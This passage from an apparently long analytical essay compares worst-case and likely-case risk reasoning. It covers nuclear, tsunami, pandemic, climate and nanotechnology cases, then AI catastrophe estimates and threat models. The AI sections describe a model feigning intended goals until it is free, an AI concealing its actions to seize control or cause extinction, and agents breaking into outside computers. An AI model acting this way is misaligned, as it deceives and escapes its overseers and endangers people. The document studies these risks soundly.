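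They could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The team had made its estimates too pessimistic by ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as staff had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. But it had probably underestimated how often a single cause would make several parts fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. If just 1% of each pump's failures come from something that also stops the other, such as a fire, both will fail about 11 times in a million.

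Researchers for the electricity industry disagreed about the direction of the error. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study understated the risk by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and more likely overstated it.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little priority to small leaks, human errors and "transients" (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down), even though the study's most useful result was that these contributed much of the risk.

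On 18 January 1979 the NRC responded to the review in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)*. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that peer review had been inadequate. Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's reactor regulation, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff."

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. The leak continued for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the NRC had paid too little attention to leaks of this size and had concentrated on large breaks. One of its members, the nuclear engineer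 Thomas Pigford, pointed out in a separate statement that analysts had predicted this type of accident. (Pigford, in *Supplemental View*, saw this as a reason not to draw new fears about reactors from it.)

The accident supported Rasmussen's ranking of the dangers, but one accident could not show whether his estimated meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, and the 50 or so plants then operating would have brought the total to roughly 400 by early 1979. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2% at Rasmussen's rate and about 10% at five times that rate, the upper end of his stated range.

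Planning for a large pipe break did help at Three Mile Island, where the containment building, designed with such a break in mind, kept nearly all the radioactivity inside. But the designers wrongly assumed that protection against the largest break would also cover small ones. A large break is obvious and triggers automatic systems, whereas a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to misread their instruments.

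### Fukushima

Japanese planners made the opposite mistake and left out an extreme event because they thought it improbable. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 sent a tsunami more than 15 metres high into the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The reactors lost almost all power and could no longer cool their fuel. More than 110,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

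Officials and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), called the disaster "beyond assumptions". The committee appointed by the Japanese government distinguished two meanings of this phrase in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). An event might be impossible to predict even with the best science, or planners might have excluded it to limit costs because they judged it improbable. The committee found that planners had excluded it.

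The probabilities were also suspect. Estimates of tsunami risk relied on the few tsunamis with detailed records. They left out older ones known mainly from historical documents, because nobody could reconstruct their source and size. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible at the site, but the company commissioned more research and did not strengthen the plant's defences in time. NAIIC, a separate commission appointed by parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen and prevented.

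The government's committee recommended preparing for a disaster of this size "regardless of its probability of occurrence". Taken literally, that is close to maximin and gives no reason to prepare for a tsunami before a meteorite. The committee's more practical advice was to analyse floods, volcanic eruptions and fires at each plant even if they were not very likely. The planners' main error was to treat a poorly measured probability as a low one. If they had taken the old tsunamis seriously, they might have reached the same conclusion by calculating expected loss in the ordinary way.

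### Worst cases in American environmental law

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write a statement of a major project's environmental effects before it goes ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left the most severe reactor accidents out of its statements. Wellock recounts that the AEC put their probability at about 1 in 100 million and therefore considered them not credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support this claim with more than judgment.

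In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, issued a rule for agencies that lacked important information about a project's possible harms. If an agency could not obtain the information, or could do so only at exorbitant cost, it had to prepare a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

Courts enforced the rule. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court considered a plan for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. It held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay, even though this was unlikely. Other courts required worst-case analyses of herbicide spraying in forests.

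The rule applied when information was missing, and somebody could always imagine a worse case, so an agency could never be sure that it had gone far enough. In 1986 the council replaced the rule. Agencies now had to say what information was missing, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted scientific methods. Low-probability catastrophes still counted as reasonably foreseeable, but only if the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence and did not rest on "pure conjecture".

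The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a proposed ski resort in Washington State. State wildlife officials feared that development around the resort could halve a herd of mule deer, and an appeals court had ordered the Forest Service to produce a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that the act itself had never required such an analysis and that the council had good reason to abandon the rule, since worst-case analysis could distort decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

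Neither version of the rule excludes a danger for being improbable, but they differ in the evidence they require. The 1986 version would have covered a tanker spill, because people know how tankers sink and what oil does to a bay. It is harder to apply to a technology with no record, where a danger can be real before anyone has credible evidence of it. Under either version, an agency could go ahead with a project once it had properly described the possible catastrophe.

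In February 2025 the council announced that it was rescinding all its regulations under the act, after President Trump revoked the executive order that had required it to issue them. The act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and each agency now follows its own procedures. But the council's rule that an improbable catastrophe can be reasonably foreseeable no longer binds all federal agencies. The rescission followed a dispute about the council's legal authority and the speed of permits, so it is not evidence that the 1986 test worked badly.

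### Britain's plan for influenza

Before Covid-19, the British government regarded a pandemic as one of the most serious risks facing the country. Its 2017 risk register gave a reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza of up to 750,000 deaths. For other new infectious diseases, which it assessed separately, the government expected several thousand people to fall ill and up to 100 to die.

Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, so it belonged in the second category. By the end of 2023 it had contributed to more than 235,000 deaths in the UK, over 2,000 times the number in the register for a new disease. The government had, however, already considered a pandemic with far more deaths than this in its influenza scenario.

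In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised planners for relying too heavily on a single scenario. It considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable after the earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses.

The choice of influenza affected what the government prepared to do. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick, buying vaccines and coping with the deaths. The reasonable worst case, which was meant to help officials prepare, contained this assumption and made some preparations look pointless. Planners gave much less thought to preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine, and had hardly considered a national lockdown or its costs.

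One defence of the planners is that influenza was the most likely cause of a pandemic, having caused those of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Officials also need a definite scenario to work out how many hospital beds or body bags to buy, and they could not write a separate plan for every possible virus. The inquiry recommended that the government assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, rather than plan for every virus. That range could have included a disease that spread before symptoms appeared or one for which no vaccine existed.

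The register's low figure for new diseases may have done more damage than its high figure for influenza, because a reader could reasonably conclude from it that anything other than influenza would be a small emergency. Both figures were supposed to describe the worst plausible outcome, but officials had assumed a new disease would behave like recent outbreaks, which health workers had contained.

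### A climate scenario with two meanings

Climate scientists need assumptions about future emissions to project future warming. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report of 2013–14, they used four main pathways. In the highest, RCP8.5, greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100. Its developers described it as a comparatively high-emissions scenario, near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy.

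RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy, and many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual". A study that applied it to crop yields or flooding could then appear to show what would happen if governments did nothing more, so a pathway near the top of the range became the expected one.

In *Nature* in 2020, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to researchers presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario, as the most likely outcome. The scenario required the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. It led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, while they expected about 3°C under the policies then in place. They were concerned partly because presenting it as likely could make cutting emissions look hopeless. They did not object to studying it as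 a worst case.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year, finding that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5 and arguing that it remained the best match up to the middle of the century. But a match over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had barely begun to diverge and the scenario's large expansion of coal was still to come. A better reason to keep studying strong warming is that moderate emissions could also cause it if climate sensitivity is high.

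*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more relative to its probability, and had hardly examined how climate change might contribute to societal collapse or human extinction. It proposed research on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could reinforce one another. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that scientists already overused implausibly high emissions scenarios, so extremes were hardly neglected.

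Kemp and colleagues wanted more research on extreme outcomes, while Burgess and colleagues criticised extreme assumptions about emissions. Both complaints can be true. A study of maize yields under RCP8.5, for example, assumes extreme emissions to estimate a fairly ordinary harm. Readers learn little from it about what would happen if harvests failed on several continents during a war, which could occur at lower temperatures.

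For CMIP7, the newest round of climate model comparisons, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues dropped emissions as high as those in the old scenario. They judged such emissions no longer plausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had grown more slowly. They kept a "high" scenario at the upper end of what they still considered plausible, so researchers can continue to study strong warming with a worst case that takes these changes into account.

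### Grey goo and toxic particles

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. Before it had many products, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). If each copy took 1,000 seconds to build, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours and, given enough material, the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days. People called this worst case "grey goo". The idea reached a wide public around 2000, when governments were starting to spend heavily on nanotechnology.

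The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology's benefits and risks. Their 2004 report discussed grey goo briefly. The academies had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and concluded that regulators did not need to consider them yet. That year, Drexler himself argued in a paper with Chris Phoenix that useful nanoscale manufacturing did not need free-living replicators and that nobody was likely to build one by accident.

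The two academies were more worried about particles that companies were already making. Dividing a material into tiny particles exposes more of its surface, which can make it more reactive, and the particles may enter parts of the body that larger ones cannot reach. Safety tests on the ordinary form of a chemical might therefore miss dangers in its nanoparticle form. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

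Later experiments gave some support to this choice. In 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014, an expert group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. Researchers concerned about particles had found a specific danger that manufacturers could reduce by changing the shape of the nanotubes.

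The philosopher Alfred Nordmann generalised the complaint about far-fetched scenarios in *If and Then* (2007). He was mainly criticising ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement. They would begin by saying, for example, that if brain implants ever allow people to share thoughts, privacy will need a new definition. A few sentences later they would discuss the new definition as an urgent problem, and readers would forget that it depended on the implants. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which he regarded as a scarce resource, on problems that might never arise.

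Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave people unprepared for technologies that did arrive, and that very serious problems can deserve attention even when they are less likely than others. Nordmann's argument does not refute this, because a calculation of expected loss accounts for the "if" by giving it a probability. It does apply to people who describe a possible catastrophe in detail and then argue as though it were going to happen. Writers who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" made much the same mistake by leaving out the condition that coal use would multiply.

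Two decades without grey goo are only weak evidence that it is unlikely. The academies' stronger argument was that nobody had described a workable mechanism. This gave regulators a reason to wait and a sign to watch for, since the judgment could change if somebody built a machine that could copy itself from common materials.

### How the errors compare

The planners who prepared for a pipe break and those who prepared for an influenza pandemic each used one severe scenario to represent a whole class of dangers. The resulting protection did not extend to a slow leak or a different virus. Both groups needed several scenarios that differed in how the harm began and spread, rather than a single, more extreme one.

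Planners at Fukushima excluded a danger based on a short record. Similarly, British officials expected in their register that new diseases would behave like recent outbreaks. In both cases, officials mistook a lack of large events in their data for evidence that such events were improbable or impossible, although older records or foreign experience suggested otherwise.

The RCP8.5 emissions pathway was useful for exploring extremes but misleading when labelled as a forecast. The 1978 environmental rule called for agencies to state a probability but set no standard of evidence for the scenario itself. The grey goo scenario would have been misleading in the same way as RCP8.5 if regulators had treated it as imminent, but the academies avoided this by asking what evidence there was for a mechanism.

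These cases cannot show whether likely harms or worst cases are the better basis in general. They are well known largely because something went wrong or people fought over them, and someone who wanted a different conclusion could choose five others. Successful precautions are especially easy to miss, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen. A fair comparison would start with a list of warnings made before the outcomes were known, and would count the false alarms and the losses they caused along with the disasters.

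## Is a catastrophe from AI a rare event?

In most disputes over older technologies, both sides agreed that the worst case was improbable and argued about how improbable it was. With AI, people disagree about whether the worst case is improbable at all. Sceptics often call an AI catastrophe a "low-probability, high-impact" event, which puts it in the same class as the regulator's Harm B. But many people who warn of one think it is fairly likely, and some expect it to happen unless AI development changes course. If they are right, they are making a likely-case argument about an extreme harm.

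### Catastrophe as the expected result

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, hold the most pessimistic view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when or how. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which doesn't require knowing where each molecule will go.

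Developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out the rules it follows, and they cannot read its goals, if it has any, from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think these goals would match what the developers wanted only by luck. They point out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any other goal could use the energy and materials that people need to live, and that people would be unable to stop it.

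This prediction is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. Someone who accepts their whole argument but expects such a ban to last could still think catastrophe is unlikely.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had earlier looked for gaps in this kind of reasoning. She outlined the case as needing three claims, each of which is open to doubt: that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that most of those goals would be disastrous for people, and that the systems would be capable of taking control of the future.

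An AI system can work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so, let alone trying to take over the world. Companies may prefer systems like this because they are more predictable. A system could also have only short-term goals. A machine whose only goal is to win its current timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources.

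Grace also questioned whether an AI's values would have to match human values exactly. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For example, an AI that didn't value avoiding boredom might aim for a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replied that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave the nose out.

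The comparison with faces is some evidence that AI systems can learn what people value, but weaker evidence that they will act on it, because a system could know human values without sharing them. Grace acknowledged that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduced the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if technical obstacles keep AI from becoming that powerful, if governments ban the research, if powerful systems have goals that people can live with, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

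A catastrophe therefore requires all four protections to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the probability of catastrophe is about 6%. It is about 66% if each chance is 90%, and 0.16% if each is 20%. To get below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, someone who considered the four equally reliable would have to give each less than a 10% chance of failing. That requires a lot of confidence in protections that nobody has tested against a superintelligence, although someone who thinks a technical obstacle is almost certain could get below the threshold with that protection alone.

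### Uncertain but far from tiny

Other researchers consider catastrophe a serious possibility, though not the expected result. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, according to an AFP report in Gulf News. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year.

Estimates like this are hard to compare because people use the same words for different events. Insiders call their personal estimate "p(doom)", but some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of researchers, asked 2,778 people about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to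 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date given | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

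Hubinger's figure is more than three times the median among the tournament's AI experts, and it covers a period about an eighth as long. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress. Part may be due to Hubinger's job. He works on AI safety, so he has probably thought about the danger more than most people, but people who find it alarming are also more likely to choose such work. Some sceptics add that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, and Anthropic is expected to sell shares to the public soon.

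Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. This objection applies equally to the claim that a catastrophe is rare. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability cannot also dismiss the danger because its probability is low.

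Stuart Russell takes the possibility of extinction from AI very seriously, but he told AFP that it does not concern current systems. He considers human misuse, such as a terrorist attack carried out with AI's help, the greater risk for the next year or two. His immediate concerns are therefore close to those of people who think extinction is remote.

### Remote extinction, plausible misuse

A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that AI safety has concentrated on far-fetched routes to extinction rather than plausible catastrophes. Its two authors, who claim no special expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers criticising what they see as apocalyptic claims about the environment. They doubt that AI systems will soon act on their own motives, but they expect governments, criminals and other groups to use AI to do great harm, and point out that software can cause terrible damage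 without being autonomous.

Some critics call misalignment an incoherent idea, because researchers describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it breaks into a website against instructions. They are right that the word covers different failures. However, an obedient system in the wrong hands and a system that ignores its users can both be dangerous, and the confusing label does not make either less likely.

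The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that superhuman AI was a distant prospect, and he still thinks so. "We are very far away," he said in September 2026 (Broad and Metz, 2026, *AI could possibly end humanity*). He would worry more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions of people than about an AI doing so. According to an article from Brookings, an American think tank, AI firms are not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity, though the problem must be faced eventually.

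Etzioni's comparison treats the risk from viruses and the risk from AI as separate. But if AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, some of the risk from viruses is also a risk from AI, and that part requires neither a superintelligence nor an escape.

The Breakthrough essay accepts some worst-case arguments. It calls a nuclear war brought about by AI "unthinkable" even if some people survived, and it proposes arguing from that worst case instead of extinction, which is more severe but harder to explain. The essay gives no probability for such a war, so a reader cannot tell whether the claim is that it is likely or only that it is less unlikely than extinction.

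The word "remote" doesn't help much either. Broad and Metz describe the risk that a pandemic wipes out most of humanity as "low, if not zero", and then cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from pandemics over 100 years. Ord's estimate is 33 times the probability of the regulator's Harm B.

### What 272 experts estimated

The most detailed recent estimates of catastrophe short of extinction come from Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. The study used the Delphi technique, and 214 people completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

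The experts considered two futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that the panel expected to be most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
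|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management systems. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

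If these numbers are even roughly right, a catastrophe from AI is not a rare event. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability slightly above 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85%. With the higher figures in the table, and 10% for each of the other 13 risks, it would be about 91%, again assuming independence.

But the risks are far from independent, and Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. Suppose two companies race to release a new model, regulators fail to stop them, and a terrorist uses the model to make a bioweapon. That disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe belonged to several categories in this way, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The panel's averages are compatible with any combined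 probability from 21.5% to near certainty, and nobody asked the experts to estimate it.

The threshold for catastrophe is another reason for caution. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, while the threshold for deaths is 1 million. The $100 billion is also less than a thousandth of annual world economic output. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. A total surveillance state would also count as a catastrophe, regardless of deaths or financial damage.

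The people who took part may be more worried than experts in general. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, of whom 20% completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who choose to study a danger probably think it matters. But only nine of the experts worked for leading AI companies, so commercial hype is unlikely to explain much of the result. When everyone chose three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second, so concern about these two risks extended beyond specialists.

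An average can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the raters gave dangerous capabilities a 90% chance of causing catastrophe and everyone else gave 4%, the average would be about 21%, though no rater gave that estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed.

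These dangers would not be rare even if the panel's estimates were much too high. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of public forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. If the true probability for dangerous capabilities were a tenth of the panel's figure, it would still be about 2%, more than 20 times the probability of Harm B.

But none of these figures is an estimate of extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the 1 million threshold. For a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% from earlier tournaments. A 21.5% chance of 1 million deaths is an expected loss of 215,000 deaths. At 800 million deaths, the tournament forecasts imply an expected loss of between 80,000 and 2.8 million. So which disaster adds more to the expected loss depends on which forecasters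 are right.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

If an AI were physically unable to cause human extinction, estimates of how likely it is to do so would hardly matter. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

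The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the resulting fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

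Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team therefore failed to rule out two of its three routes to extinction. It identified four things an AI would need for any of them: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to conceal what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating as society collapsed. Vermeer thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarised the report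 as finding that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause considerable devastation.

The Breakthrough essay finds RAND's results inconsistent. RAND counted only existing warheads, but an AI that could secretly take over enough factories to overheat the planet could presumably use them to make more. The essay also objects to RAND's standard. RAND set nuclear war aside because it might kill only hundreds of millions or billions of people, but a government would still have reason to worry about a war that deadly.

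The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, made a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It saw no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods that people had already thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

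Applied to the whole world, that ratio would mean about 1 million deaths, the number Saeri and colleagues used as their threshold for catastrophe. But the comparison is weak, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb other cities. An AI would need an equally credible threat of force. A reader of the Observatory's reply pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The study helps show how hard killing everyone would be, but it doesn't assess how likely an AI is to take control by other means.

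### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that AI could cause two kinds of existential catastrophe. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. RAND and most of its critics imagine this kind, in which an AI sets out to do something terrible. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller harms build up and worsen one another until society is too weak to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

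Her example combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. People who no longer trust any news source find it harder to agree on how to respond to mass unemployment. A government that cannot keep order may turn to surveillance, which further reduces trust. No single step is an existential catastrophe, and each resembles something people already complain about. A large cyberattack might then cause a collapse from which society never recovers.

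Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Ordinary people have some power over governments and companies because these institutions need their work, spending and consent. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, strikes, boycotts and votes may lose their force, and people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Broad and Metz mention a similar fear, that AI could gradually hoard the world's economic resources and deprive people of food, housing or medicine.

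If catastrophes can accumulate, the regulator's two programmes may not be true alternatives. Suppose Harm A weakens society in a way that makes Harm B more likely, so that preventing A also lowers B's probability by 1 in 10,000. This would prevent another 1,000 expected deaths, raising the total prevented by the programme against A from 900 to 1,900. The programme against B would still prevent more, but an analyst who left out the connection would miss over half of the benefit of preventing A.

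The panel's answers suggest that many experts take the possibility seriously. They estimated a 12.8% chance that false information, one of the most familiar problems with AI, would cause a catastrophe within five years. But the survey included no question about how this would happen, and a list of worsening problems is not evidence that they reinforce one another. Societies also adapt, for example by passing laws or learning to distrust fake videos. Without a specific mechanism, almost any present harm could be described as a step towards extinction, just as one could imagine a worst case for almost any technology. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether places with more of these problems recover more slowly from shocks such as floods and bank failures.

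### What a 1% risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones showed in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that worst-case arguments need not depend on tiny probabilities or on the value of future generations, although their critics often assume they do. He used the value of a statistical life, which Weitzman had also used in his model of climate catastrophe.

If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, one of them can be expected to die. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the risk is spread over 20 years, it would justify spending around 5% of national income a year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

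Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He also built a model in which spending can be only partly effective. In most of the cases he considered, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

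The result depends on the probability, but less sensitively than an argument about astronomical numbers does. At Harm B's probability of 1 in 1,000, removing the risk of everyone's death would still be worth $10,000 per person. At 1 in 30 million, the median when survey respondents answered in the form "1 in X", it would be worth about 33 cents. The method is least reliable for large risks, because its value for a life comes from choices about small ones. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, more than most people could ever pay.

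Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already apply to road safety, justifies spending far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters than governments do now. In their view, an argument based on all future generations would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. They thought voters would accept a policy based on the interests of living people, and that it would reduce the risk by almost as much.

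The same arithmetic gives a much smaller figure for the catastrophes in the expert survey. The panel thought that pragmatic measures would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 1 million people, that reduction prevents 100,000 expected deaths, worth $1 trillion at the American value. This is about $120 for each person in the world, compared with $100,000 for removing a 1% risk of extinction. Combining the survey's probabilities with the losses from extinction would therefore overstate the benefit of these measures.

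All of these sums depend on the money reducing the risk. At a 1% risk of extinction, a programme that costs $1,000 per person is worth funding if it removes a hundredth of that risk. A programme that removes none of the risk isn't worth funding, however large the risk is. A ban could even increase the risk if it moved development to less careful companies or countries. It would also deprive people of any benefits AI would have brought them, which is why Vermeer rejects a shutdown even though he accepts that extinction is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody will enjoy those benefits if AI kills everyone. The expert survey cannot settle this dispute, because Saeri and colleagues did not define "pragmatic" measures or ask which ones would work.

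## What do failures already seen reveal about larger ones?

The experts who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe relied on judgment because there were no past catastrophes to count. They could consider smaller failures, and many more of these happened in 2026. In several, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of outside organisations. If such failures are evidence about the chance of a much larger one, the record used to support arguments about likely harms can also help to check arguments about worst cases.

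Analysts can reason from small events to large ones in three main ways. They can extrapolate along a known law, work out how close each near miss came to disaster, or decide in advance how much a particular sign should change a forecast.

### Extrapolating from small asteroids

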